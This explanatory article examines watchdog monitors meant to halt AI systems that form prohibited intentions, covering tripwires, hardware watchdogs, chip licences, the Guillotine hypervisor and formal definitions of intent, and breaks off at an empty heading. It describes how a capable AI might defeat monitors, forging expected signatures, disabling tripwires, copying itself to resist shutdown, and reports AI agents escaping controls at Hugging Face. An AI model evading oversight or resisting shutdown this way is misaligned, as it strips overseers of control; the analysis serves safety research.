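# Watchdog monitors that halt an AI system when it shows prohibited intentions

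## The proposal and the claims it depends on

A watchdog monitor for artificial intelligence (AI) is a small, separate component that observes an AI system, called the *main system*, and halts it or blocks its actions when it forms a prohibited intention, such as a plan to kill someone. The *monitor* might be a chip on the same circuit board, a piece of firmware (the low-level software inside a device) or a second program on another computer. It is named after the watchdog timer, a hardware counter that resets a computer unless the running program restarts the counter in time. The monitor works similarly, but it is triggered by a prohibited intention instead of a frozen program.

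The idea also appeals to people outside engineering. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) quoted US President Donald Trump, who expects people will always have a way to stop a robot: "We'll have a little gear. Boom."

The strongest case for such a monitor is that nobody can yet guarantee that a highly capable AI system will have only acceptable aims, so at least one safety measure should work whatever those aims turn out to be. On this view, a monitor can do that because it only has to determine whether the main system is planning to kill a person, and it has no goals, learning or planning of its own. It runs on its own hardware with its own power supply, and the main system has no channel for rewriting it. A needless halt does little harm compared with a death, so designers can set the monitor to stop the main system whenever there is doubt. The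 monitor can also be used alongside other precautions. If training has already given the main system decent aims, the monitor does not intervene, and the owner has only spent the price of a chip.

### The four parts of a monitor

Every monitor of this kind has four parts: something it observes, a rule, a verdict and a response. Suppose a household robot cooks, cleans and brings an elderly resident her pills, and its maker adds a monitor to stop it from killing her.

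The maker must first choose what the monitor observes. The monitor could read the commands sent to the robot's motors, the images from its cameras, the list of steps its planning software produces, or the numbers inside the neural network that does the planning. This choice matters because a robot carrying a bread knife to the table where the resident sits may send its motors the same commands until the last second, whether it is about to slice a loaf or stab her. The list of steps might separate the two cases from the start, but only if the robot keeps such a list and the list really governs what it does.

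The rule can refer only to what the monitor observes. If the monitor receives camera footage and motor commands, the maker could forbid any blade within half a metre of a person. A machine can roughly check that, but the rule doesn't test for intention. It stops the robot from slicing bread at the table and lets it hand over ten times the proper dose of tablets. A ban on plans that include a person's death is closer to what the maker wants, but someone has to define "plan" and "death" in terms a machine can apply.

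The monitor applies the rule to the observations to reach a verdict, often by comparing a score with a threshold. A *miss* is a prohibited case that the monitor passes, and a *false alarm* is a permitted case that it stops. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The harm from false alarms is closer to the harm from misses than the argument for the monitor suggests, since a false alarm in this house may mean that the resident goes without her heart medicine.

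When the monitor detects a prohibited intention, it might refuse a single command, cut power to the motors or call a person. Cutting the power is the simplest of these, but the resident could fall if the robot is steadying them on the stairs at the time.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) expresses the verdict and the response as two functions. Harm(R, D) returns "true" if running the program R on the input D will harm humans. Control(R, D) disables the run if Harm returns "true" and allows it otherwise, so the response can be no better than the verdict. However, Harm concerns what will happen, not what the main system intends. It would return "true" for a robot that harms the resident by mistakenly fetching the wrong tablets, but not for one whose plan to kill her fails without harming anyone.

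### The reference monitor

Computer security has had a similar component for half a century. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described it for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson's panel was worried about malicious users with legitimate accounts who write programs to get at data above their clearance. Guards and locked doors don't stop these users, because they are already allowed to use the computer.

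The panel proposed a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program. The monitor looks up each attempt in a table of authorised uses. Each row stands for a user or program, each column for something it might use, and each cell lists the permitted kinds of access, such as reading or writing. The monitor allows an attempt only if the matching cell permits it.

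Anderson attached three requirements. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, since a user who can alter it can switch off the protection. It must always be invoked, because any program allowed to skip the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the other requirements itself. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

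Anderson applied these requirements to a commercial machine of the day, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III, which failed them. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a reference monitor of a sort. To read or write files, however, the program had to call the operating system's supervisor, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. The supervisor could not qualify as the monitor either, because with its supporting software it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely. Nor was the system safe from tampering, since people hired to break into GCOS III had repeatedly succeeded.

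Schneider's *Science of Security*, a later set of lecture slides on the history of the field, gives a slightly different list: the monitor gains control at every event that matters to the policy, blocks any event that would violate it, and is protected against subversion. The list omits smallness, which makes some sense because smallness doesn't change what a monitor does, only whether anyone has grounds to trust it.

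The AI proposal uses all of this, but two features of the original do not carry over easily. First, administrators fill in the access table beforehand, so the monitor can look up each decision without using judgement. Nobody can draw up a comparable table of intentions. Second, Anderson held that designers had to build security in from the start and that adding it later was unlikely to succeed, whereas the AI proposal usually involves adding a monitor to a finished system.

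### Tripwires

The usual term for this idea in writing on AI is *tripwire*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used it in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a mechanism that runs diagnostic tests on an AI system, possibly without the system's knowledge, and shuts it down if it finds signs of dangerous activity. *Superintelligence 13* (Grace, 2014), a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, says that a tripwire might test a system's behaviour, ability or content. A behaviour tripwire might detect an attempt to use a forbidden network connection. An ability tripwire responds when the system scores too well, or improves too fast, on tests of skill.

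Content tripwires are the watchdog proposal under another name. They examine the system's internal processes and, in the most ambitious version, its beliefs and plans. Bostrom hoped that such a tripwire might detect the moment an AI first forms the intention to hide its real intentions. He also noted that some neural networks store information in ways that need not match human concepts, so they may contain no legible intention for a tripwire to find. He thought tripwires were a valuable extra precaution during development but doubted that they could restrain a full superintelligence, meaning a system far beyond the best human minds in practically every field. He added that even a perfect tripwire is useless if an impatient project team switches the system back on.

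The term "tripwire" has since come to be used more loosely. *Tripwire*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum that often discusses AI risk, defines it as a mechanism that detects signs of misalignment and automatically shuts the system down. This definition covers more than particular plans, because misalignment is a lasting fault in a system's aims.

Anderson's requirement of tamper-proofing also applies to tripwires. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) pointed out that an AI with full control over its own hardware might bypass or remove its tripwires. They suggested security boundaries inside the containing system to keep the AI from disabling the tripwires or learning what they are. Anderson's three requirements don't include keeping the access table secret, but a tripwire may depend on surprise.

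### Off switches and built-in rules

People often confuse the monitor with two other devices. One is the off switch, where a person watches the AI and decides whether to stop it, and the machinery only carries out the decision. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, says that relying on human judgement in this way requires people to be able to tell when the AI should stop and then to act on it, though they may be tempted to keep enjoying what the AI does for them. *The “big red button” is too late*, a 2018 article, argues for continual automatic testing because a person might not reach an emergency button in time. An automatic monitor removes the delay and the temptation, at least until the halt, but it needs a rule precise enough to apply without human judgement.

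The other device is a rule inside the main system. A famous example is the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. The software that plans the robot's actions also interprets the law. Alfonseca and colleagues consider three assumptions behind such laws flawed: that programmers are willing to write them in, that programmers are able to, and that the AI cannot get beyond them by itself. Moving the rule into a separate monitor addresses only the last assumption, because somebody must still be willing and able to write the rule.

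Real arrangements mix these types. According to Axios, OpenAI overhauled its response system after AI agents escaped their intended controls and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An AI "security guard" now reads the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before it answers or acts, and alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. The staff must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Detection is therefore automatic, but people carry out the halt. OpenAI's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would make the arrangement a monitor in the full sense, although not a simple one.

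### Five claims

For the watchdog to work as its supporters describe, five things have to be true.

1. *The prohibited intention has a definition that a machine can check.* A jury can convict someone of murder without any formula for intent. A monitor has no such latitude. It needs a test that it can run on data, and the test has to come out right for the overdose and the bread knife alike.

2. *The monitor can observe what the definition refers to.* If the definition mentions a plan, then something in the main system must correspond to the plan, and the monitor must have access to it. A wire to the robot's motors carries no plans.

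3. *The monitor can reach a correct verdict.* Access to the right data is not enough if nobody knows how to interpret it. Conitzer makes this complaint about tripwires in general: the people who build them may have no idea which signs matter or how to find them, and an AI that is trying to stay hidden makes the job harder still.

4. *The monitor's simplicity does not defeat it against a more capable main system.* A method that works on a robot of modest ability may fail on one that can work out how the monitor operates and form its plans accordingly.

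5. *The halt comes in time, cannot be prevented and leaves matters safe.* These are really three demands, and the robot on the stairs shows that a prompt and unstoppable halt can still do damage.

Sceptics of AI risk tend to regard halting the AI as the easy part. Grace quotes a reviewer of Bostrom's book, Brian Clegg, who wanted more thought about pulling the plug by hand, if necessary by shutting down the power station that feeds the AI. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), an earlier paper by Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy on artificial general intelligence (AI at roughly human level across most mental tasks), accepts that people can easily stop present software by turning off the hardware. It describes containment as the problem of making this work for more capable systems. *The shutdown problem*, a philosophical article, explains why that could be hard. Most goals are easier to achieve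 for an agent that is still running, so agents with many different goals have a reason to prevent their own shutdown, for instance by disabling the switch or copying themselves to new servers. Shutting down one power station would not stop copies running on other grids.

The claims can fail separately. A monitor might recognise every murderous plan but cut the power a second too late, or have a flawless switch but fail to detect when it should be used. Making one claim easier to meet can also undermine another. A designer who gives up on defining intention can use a rule about blades and distances instead. That makes observation and verdict much easier, but the monitor then checks movements rather than intentions, so it misses the overdose. Anderson's requirements, where a designer can meet them, do a lot to keep the main system from bypassing or altering the monitor, but they don't help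 to define intention.

### Why simplicity attracts and worries people

Much of the proposal's appeal comes from the monitor's small size. An engineer can read a short program from beginning to end and check what it does in each case. Testing alone cannot give the same assurance. Anderson noted that the "tiger teams" that tried to break into computers could reveal flaws but could never show that none remained, so a team's failure to break in left the system's security unknown. A simple monitor also seems to raise no questions about motives. A circuit that compares a signal with a threshold has no aims that could conflict with its task, and the main system cannot persuade it, threaten it or conspire with it, so it seems to need no monitor of its own.

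The monitor's small size also limits what it can recognise. To stop the overdose, the household monitor must be able to identify a lethal dose, which depends on the drug, the resident's weight and the other tablets she takes. To stop the next plan, it may need information about wiring, allergies or what happens to a frail person in an unheated house in January. A monitor that covered every way in which the robot might plan a death would need much of the same information about the world that the robot has. Each addition makes the monitor harder to inspect, and long before it covered every case, its maker would probably stop writing rules by hand and train a neural network to do the judging. Anderson thought 300,000 instructions were too many to verify, and a network with billions of learned parameters would be even harder to verify. Somebody would then also have to establish that the monitor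 has no aims of its own.

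## How hardware watchdogs work and what they can observe

### The watchdog timer

A watchdog timer is about as simple as a monitor can be. Suppose one counts down from 100 milliseconds and resets the computer when it reaches zero. The program on the computer has an instruction that restarts the count at 100. A healthy program runs that instruction every 20 milliseconds, so the count never falls below 80. If the program freezes just after restarting the count, the timer resets the computer 100 milliseconds later. The wide margin keeps the timer from interrupting a program that is only slow, since the program can miss three restarts in a row and still make the fourth with 20 milliseconds left.

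The timer detects only when the program restarts it, not what the program does in between. If the software in the household robot counts out ten times the proper dose of tablets but restarts the timer every 20 milliseconds, the timer never intervenes. Some timers also reset the computer when the program restarts them too soon, which catches a program stuck in a short loop but not one that does the wrong thing while restarting the timer on schedule.

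A reset also works better for a frozen program than for a bad plan. It clears the working memory and restarts the stored program, which helps if the fault arose only in that run. If the robot's tendency to plan a killing lies in the stored program, the robot will still have it after the reset.

### Watchdog processors

A watchdog processor is a small second processor that compares the main processor's behaviour with information engineers supply beforehand, so it observes far more than a timer does. Mahmood and McCluskey's *Concurrent error detection using watchdog processors* (1988) surveys the designs of the time. An alternative is replication, in which two identical processors run the same program and a circuit compares their results. Neither method needs a list of possible faults, but a watchdog processor takes less hardware because it checks selected features of the main processor's work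 instead of repeating all of it.

The method has two phases. During setup, engineers work out facts about the program's correct behaviour and load them into the watchdog. During checking, the watchdog collects the corresponding facts while the main processor runs and signals an error if the two sets differ.

Many of these facts concern control flow, meaning the order in which a processor carries out the parts of a program. Take a pill dispenser whose program has four blocks:

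- Block A reads the clock and the prescription. If a tablet is due, it passes control to block B, and otherwise to block C.
- Block B releases a tablet and passes control to block D.
- Block C updates the display and passes control to block D.
- Block D writes a line in the log and returns to block A.

The permitted steps are therefore A to B, A to C, B to D, C to D and D to A. If the main processor jumps from B to C, the watchdog signals an error.

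The watchdog can also check that each block contains the right instructions. During setup, the engineers' software computes a *signature* for every block, a short number derived from its instructions. If the instructions in block B have the codes 13, 7 and 22, a very simple signature would be their sum, 42. As the main processor fetches these instructions from memory, the watchdog adds up the codes and compares the total with 42. If an electrical disturbance turns the 7 into a 5, the total is 40 and the watchdog detects the fault.

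Two errors can cancel out in a sum, so practical designs use formulas less prone to this. With a good 16-bit signature, a random corruption has about a 1 in 65,536 chance of producing the expected value. Other designs give each block an arbitrary number, which the main processor sends to the watchdog when it enters the block. This lets the watchdog check the order of the blocks but not the instructions inside them.

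Mahmood and McCluskey caution that these schemes verify only that the main processor followed an allowed sequence, which isn't necessarily the correct one. Suppose a fault corrupts the clock reading at three in the afternoon, and block A wrongly concludes that the nine o'clock tablet is due. Control passes from A to B to D, and the resident gets her tablet six hours early, even though every step is on the list and every signature matches.

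A watchdog can also check how a program uses memory. In the scheme that the survey describes, each part of a program has a list of the data it may use and what it may do with them, and the watchdog compares every memory access with that list. Block B, for example, might be allowed to read the prescription but not to change it. This works like the access table of a reference monitor, applied within one program. It would stop a faulty block from overwriting the prescription, but it couldn't detect whether a block was reading the prescription to fill it or to choose a dangerous combination of drugs.

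Finally, the watchdog can test the program's outputs against *assertions*, statements that should always be true of them. An engineer might require at least six hours between tablets, which would catch the early tablet that the control-flow check passed. *The Watchdog Task* (Ersoz, Andrews and McCluskey, 1985) describes a software watchdog that checks assertions and can run on the same processor as the program it checks. This saves hardware but gives up the physical separation that makes the watchdog proposal for AI attractive.

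Of these checks, assertions come closest to what the resident cares about. They also depend most on the engineer's foresight, because someone has to think of each unacceptable output and write a rule against it. For example, a rule about the time between tablets doesn't cover unsafe use of the bread knife.

Mahmood and McCluskey conclude that a watchdog can detect a large number of errors by monitoring control flow and memory access. That is a good result for such a small piece of hardware, but these errors disturb the running of a program, and an AI system could plan to kill someone while its program runs normally.

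### Why the method does not carry over to intentions

A watchdog processor compares what the main processor does with what its program should make it do. This is a good test for faults because a fault is a departure from the program. But if a neural network that has learned to make plans produces a plan to poison the resident, the watchdog would miss it, because the processor computing the plan is working properly. It fetches the right instructions in the right order and reads only the memory it is allowed to read. Replication wouldn't help either, since two copies of the network with the same inputs and settings would produce the same plan, and the comparison circuit would detect no difference.

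Engineers could try to fix this by loading the watchdog with a description of acceptable plans instead of correct execution. During setup, they would then have to define a prohibited intention, and the whole proposal depends on that definition. Software can derive the pill dispenser's signatures automatically because the program contains all the information needed, but a file of learned parameters contains no list of acceptable plans to derive them from.

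Hardware signals are another difficulty. A monitor on a circuit board can record instructions, memory addresses, power draw, temperature and network traffic. In conventional software, these can reveal a lot about what a program is doing, because the programmer has usually given different jobs to different blocks of code. The pill dispenser releases a tablet only when it runs block B, so a monitor can detect an upcoming release by watching for block B.

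A language model does the same kind of calculation for harmless and harmful text. It converts text into lists of numbers and multiplies them by large tables of learned parameters, one layer after another, to calculate which *token* (a word or piece of a word) should come next. Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, has a version with 405 billion parameters. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so the model performs about 810 billion operations per token, whether it is writing a recipe for mushroom soup or a plan to poison the resident with death caps. In both cases, the processor runs the same instructions and reads the parameters from the same places in memory, and only the values of the numbers passing through differ.

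Longer texts take more computation, and some models send different tokens through different groups of parameters, so the pattern of memory use varies with the subject. Power draw can also vary a little with the numbers a chip is multiplying. A hardware watchdog might detect these variations, but its designers would need to know which ones accompany an intention to kill. A detective novel, a leaflet on poisonous fungi and a murder plan share much of their vocabulary, so the variations probably wouldn't separate them cleanly.

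Hardware signals are more useful for detecting broad types of activity. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists classifying workloads from external measurements as one way to monitor a data centre. Training a model and running a finished one make different demands on chips and on the connections between them, so such measurements may show which is happening. A network monitor can also count the bytes that leave a building. At two bytes per parameter, the largest version of Llama 3.1 takes up about 810 gigabytes, so a limit on outgoing data could at least slow an attempt to copy it elsewhere. These rules work because the forbidden event is itself a movement of data or a type of computation, which planning a murder is not.

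A monitor with access to the chip's memory could also copy the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes. If the network represents a plan at all, the activations probably contain it, but the monitor would still need a way to interpret them. Researchers try to interpret them with probes, small classifiers that they train to detect a particular property from the activations, but the reliability of the verdict then depends on that training and not on the hardware.

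Deliberate behaviour also undermines the statistical case for trusting watchdogs. The one-in-65,536 chance of missing a corrupted block assumes that the block is no more likely to have the expected signature than any other signature. Electrical disturbances satisfy this assumption because they have no connection with the signature formula. A capable program that knows the formula might choose instructions that produce the expected signature, and the calculation would then no longer apply. Similarly, a watchdog's success against accidental faults is no basis for predicting what share of deliberate plans it would detect.

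A stronger signature, called a cryptographic *hash*, can solve part of this problem. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash value. This gives good protection against a main system that tampers with its own program, but none against one that makes its plans with the program its owner approved.

### Chip licences

Several groups have proposed hardware specifically for controlling AI. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed an operating licence for the specialised chips in data centres. A protected security module in each chip would check whether the chip's firmware and software are valid and up to date. Where a licence applies, the module would also check for a current licence key, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. If any check failed, the module would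 block the chip from operating.

The licence works rather like a watchdog timer, except that people outside the computer, not the main system, have to renew it. If they stop renewing it, the chip stops. The module has no way to determine that an AI system has become dangerous, so someone else must notice the danger and withhold the next key. The chip then stops after a delay that depends on how long each key lasts.

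CNAS designed the scheme mainly for export controls, so it has to withstand a person or company trying to use a chip without permission. The proposal also includes verification, in which a chip's user proves a claim about a computation without revealing confidential data. The user might prove how much computation a training run took or which dataset it used. This information is useful to a regulator, but it doesn't show what the model later plans to do.

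Chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA already have many of the necessary features. iPhones use on-chip mechanisms to block unauthorised applications. But CNAS warned that commercial versions usually can't resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. It estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make them secure enough.

Later designs try to make the check harder to defeat or more flexible. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes thousands of security blocks spread across each chip, each of which checks for a current authorisation. This would remove the single point of attack that firmware-based designs offer someone with physical access. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, describe a "guarantee processor" that is attached to an AI chip and makes verifiable claims about the chip's past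 and future behaviour. It could enforce more varied rules than a licence, but somebody still has to express each rule in terms of computations that the processor can check.

### Watchdogs on the data bus

The proposal closest in name to the watchdog monitor is in *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* (Wittkotter and Yampolskiy, 2021), a paper on artificial superintelligence (ASI). It proposes placing separate hardware watchdogs on the data bus, which carries data between a computer's processor and its other parts. Software on the processor can't reach a disk or network without using the bus, so it can't bypass a watchdog there. Each watchdog keeps instructions and data on separate internal paths, so nothing it receives from the main processor can run as a program. Owners could add some of these watchdogs to existing computers through special cables or connectors.

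The table sets out the four watchdogs, with an example for each of something harmful that its check would pass.

| Component | What it checks | Harmful case that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Executable watchdog | Whether the hash of each program file matches an approved value | An approved planning program that plans a poisoning |
| Content watchdog | Access to users' files, and whether an AI stores its own data in file formats meant for people | Permitted reading of a prescription to find a dangerous drug combination |
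| Network watchdog | Whether data packets fit certified patterns | A properly formatted order for rat poison |
| Processor watchdog | Whether memory contains altered programs, and whether software is secretly using devices | An unaltered program that sends ordinary commands to the robot's arm |

The processor watchdog freezes the main processor without warning for a millisecond while it examines the memory, so tampering would be risky for an AI system that wanted to avoid detection. Many of the checks would also help against ordinary malware, which typically arrives as an unapproved program or alters an approved one.

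Wittkotter and Yampolskiy write that it is important to determine an ASI's intention as well as whether it broke a rule, but none of their components detects intentions directly. They rely mainly on deterrence, arguing that credible punishment combined with random, secret detection of violations is a "sufficient substitute" for finding out what an ASI is thinking. If an ASI covers up a violation, they also take this as evidence that it acted deliberately.

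The argument has some force for rules that an AI system might break many times, such as limits on its use of storage or networks. It is much weaker for killing, because evidence of the first violation arrives too late to save the victim. Deterrence also works only if the main system cares about punishment. The paper concedes that an out-of-control ASI might not grasp the consequences of attacking people, so deterrence alone is not enough.

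### Guillotine

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) describes a more thorough form of isolation that uses a hypervisor, which is software that runs other programs and controls their access to the hardware. An ordinary hypervisor often shares processor cores and memory with the programs it supervises. A program can sometimes exploit this sharing to infer what the hypervisor is doing, for example from small differences in timing.

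Guillotine prevents this by using separate cores. The AI model's code runs on *model cores*, and the hypervisor runs on *hypervisor cores*, which have their own memory that the model cores are not physically connected to. But a hypervisor core can pause a model core, inspect its memory, move it forward one instruction at a time or cut its power. It can also stop a running model from creating new executable code.

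To use a network, a disk or a graphics processor, the model must place a request in a shared area of memory. A hypervisor core examines the request and, if it is reasonable, operates the device itself and returns the result. All the model's inputs and outputs therefore pass through hypervisor-controlled channels, which Mickens and colleagues call ports. The design has six levels of isolation, from normal operation under these restrictions to physical destruction of the equipment. It also applies the principle of the watchdog timer to the monitor and the people in charge of it. The hypervisor cores and the administrators' console exchange regular "heartbeat" signals, and the system goes offline if either side stops receiving them.

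The architecture largely meets Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor. The model can't reach the hypervisor's memory, and it can use devices only through ports. The hypervisor can also be simpler than a conventional one because it doesn't share its cores with other programs, and its designers want a mathematical proof that its code is correct.

But a separate "misbehavior detector" decides whether the model is misbehaving. Mickens and colleagues write that defining rogue AI behaviour is "a subtle matter involving interdisciplinary reasoning", and they treat the detector as a black box that receives observations and returns a decision. They suggest it could, for example, look for suspicious prompts, remove dangerous outputs or interrupt the model when its computation enters a problematic region. Their example alarms, a hardware error on a hypervisor core and an abnormal memory state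 on a model core, resemble the faults that watchdog processors detect.

The detector belongs to Guillotine's trusted base, the part of the system that has to work for the rest to be secure. A mathematical proof about the hypervisor's code would show that it carries out the detector's decisions correctly, but not that those decisions are right. If the detector is a large neural network, the system as a whole is no longer small enough to verify. Guillotine is still valuable to anyone who already has a good detector, because it provides unusually complete observations and a strong response. The Guillotine paper acknowledges that the system would increase the cost of running a model, and suggests that governments should require it for models that pose systemic risks.

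### Chip-level mechanisms in late 2026

By December 2026, the chip-level mechanism most widely discussed in public was a tracking tool, NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service. NVIDIA (2026) presents it as a way for operators to monitor large fleets of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation. Customers install a program on their servers that sends measurements to NVIDIA's cloud. According to *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* (Jacobs), these measurements cover power use, temperature, memory bandwidth, the connections between chips and how busy each chip is. The service also checks that servers have matching software versions. On NVIDIA's two newest generations of chips, it can confirm cryptographically that the components are genuine and their configuration is intact.

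An operator can learn a good deal from this data about the condition of the equipment, but very little about the purpose of a computation. Jacobs reports that NVIDIA also gave Fleet Intelligence no ability to disable GPUs or change their behaviour, to avoid concerns about back doors and kill switches. The CNAS licence could halt a chip, but it wouldn't detect what an AI system running on the chip was planning. A device that combined the two could both monitor a chip and halt it, but it would still need a rule for inferring a prohibited intention, such as murder, from power readings.

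Governments mainly want these tools to find smuggled chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one method, in which a server at a known location sends a signal to a chip and the chip replies with proof of its identity. The round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Network delays can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not closer, as long as the reply really comes from that chip.

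On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI computing power would have to use Fleet Intelligence. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the service already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, but that NVIDIA had not given a timetable or the exact method for checking locations during audits. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders agreed the same week to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill. The Act, which was not yet law, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for tracking their location or monitoring inventories.

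These developments have made the 2025 assessment by Barnett and colleagues partly out of date. It rated both hardware-enabled location tracking and hardware-enabled monitoring of computation as low in technological readiness, a grade for technologies that lacked working prototypes or had important aspects still undefined. Location tracking is now in commercial use, at least in a form that relies on software the customer installs. Controls on the use of chips have also advanced, but more through law and record-keeping than hardware. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a US rule of November 2026 that requires a licence to supply certain chips to data centres if they give companies based in China and some other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The rule depends on who the customer is and how much computing power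 it can use, so a data centre could comply fully while a permitted customer's AI system planned a killing.

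## What it means for a program to intend a death

A monitor that halts an AI system for intending to kill someone must distinguish intending a death from causing, predicting or wishing for one. If a household robot fetches the wrong tablets by mistake and the resident dies, the robot has caused her death without intending it. An insurer's program that estimates her chance of dying this year makes a prediction but does nothing to bring her death about. A program that manages her nephew's money might give a higher score to futures in which she dies early, but if it takes no step towards her death, it has at most something like a wish.

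Foreseeing a death is harder to separate from intending one because the program acts in both cases. A hospital program may assign the last intensive-care bed to one patient even though it calculates that another patient will die as a result. The second patient's death contributes nothing to the program's goal, and the plan would work just as well if that patient recovered.

*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) uses the AI researchers Cohen and Levesque's definition of intent as "choice with commitment". People can intend things they don't want to do, such as exercise, and they need not intend every side effect they expect. Researchers haven't agreed on a more exact definition, and a monitor can't check for commitment until someone works out what it looks like in a program. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, describes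 finding a universally accepted formal definition as an open problem and notes that a well-known textbook called the attempt to write one "the road to hell".

### Direct, oblique and ulterior intent

Criminal courts have decided questions of intent for centuries. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) draws mainly on English and American law to write definitions that could apply to a program. It starts from law so that a developer's idea of intent has some chance of matching a court's.

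*Direct intent* means acting in order to bring a result about, as an end or as a means. Under Ashton's definition, an agent directly intends a result if four conditions hold:

- The agent could have chosen a different action.
- It can observe or infer the result.
- By its own estimate, the action can cause the result.
- It aims at the result, either explicitly or implicitly. The aim is implicit if the agent had another action that it expected to be less likely to cause the result.

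An agent also intends the steps it must take to achieve its aim. In a 1960 English case, a man bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption, and the court found that he had still intended to corrupt a public official. By the same reasoning, if a robot kills a guard because it can't otherwise reach a vault, it directly intends the guard's death, even if it would have preferred the vault to be unguarded.

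A person can intend a result that is unlikely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he expects to miss still intends to kill, and Ashton points out that otherwise people could go unpunished for attempting crimes that were unlikely to succeed. A person can also intend a result that is impossible. Someone who plants a fake bomb, believing it is real, can be guilty of attempted murder in England. Both rules suit a monitor, which has to act before anyone knows whether the plan will succeed.

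*Oblique intent* means acting while knowing that a result is practically certain, without aiming at it. The standard example is a man who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. He is not trying to kill the passengers, but he knows they will die if the bomb explodes. English judges tell juries that they may find intent in such a case only if death or serious injury was a virtual certainty and the defendant knew it.

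Under Ashton's definition for algorithms, an agent that intends one result obliquely intends another if, by its own estimate, the other is almost certain given either the action or the plan's success. The second condition covers plans that will probably fail. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) gives the example of a plane bomb that has a 1.5% chance of exploding. The passengers will probably survive the flight, but they die in every case where the bomber gets his money, so he obliquely intends their deaths.

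An agent has *ulterior intent* if it is committed now to taking some future action should a certain situation arise, and would intend the result of that action. The commitment can be conditional. In a US case, a carjacker argued that he had no intent to kill because he would have shot the drivers only if they had refused to hand over their keys. The Supreme Court rejected the argument.

The watchdog proposal depends heavily on ulterior intent because the monitor is supposed to halt the main system when it forms a plan. That is earlier than English law would punish an attempt, which requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory". A program that has stopped learning has a fixed response to every situation, so in a sense it is already committed to all of those responses. Ashton notes that such a program might count as committing a crime from the moment it is deployed if it would commit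 one in some future circumstance. A monitor that applied the definition strictly might have to halt a security robot as soon as it was deployed because of what it would do in an unlikely event such as a siege.

### A test based on guarantees

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines direct intent in a way that can be calculated. Its example is Alice, who waters her plants so that they will grow. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so growth is her reason for watering and she intends it.

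In the first version of the test, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if another action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. "Good" refers to the agent's *utility*, a number that measures how much the agent values how things turn out.

Suppose a program can poison a man to get its owner an inheritance. The inheritance is worth 100, and the effort and risk of poisoning him reduce that by 5, so poisoning is worth 95. Waiting is worth 0 because the man stays alive. Now suppose he is guaranteed to die even if the program waits. Waiting is then worth 100, because the owner gets the inheritance without the program poisoning anyone. Since guaranteeing the man's death makes waiting worth more than poisoning, the program intends the death.

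In the second case, a robotic surgeon operates on a patient who will certainly die without surgery, and the patient dies during the operation. Survival is worth 100, death is worth 0 and the operation succeeds 70% of the time, so operating is worth 70 and withholding surgery is worth 0. Guaranteeing death without surgery leaves the value of withholding at 0, because the patient would have died anyway, so the robot doesn't intend the death. Guaranteeing survival without surgery raises that value to 100, which shows that survival was the robot's reason for operating.

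Finally, a program that runs a factory chooses between two processes. One earns 100 and poisons the water of a nearby village, and the other is clean and earns 60. The program's utility is the factory's earnings. If the villagers were guaranteed to die even under the clean process, that process would still earn only 60, so the program would still choose the one that earns 100. The program therefore doesn't intend the deaths, although it kills the villagers and may have predicted every death correctly.

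Giving the program some concern for the villagers doesn't change the result. If their deaths counted as a loss of 30, the poisonous process would be worth 70, and the program would still choose it over the clean one at 60. Guaranteeing the deaths under the clean process would lower its value to 30. The test therefore gives the same result for a program that is indifferent to the villagers and one that would prefer to spare them but puts more weight on what it gains from the poisonous process.

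### The later versions of the test

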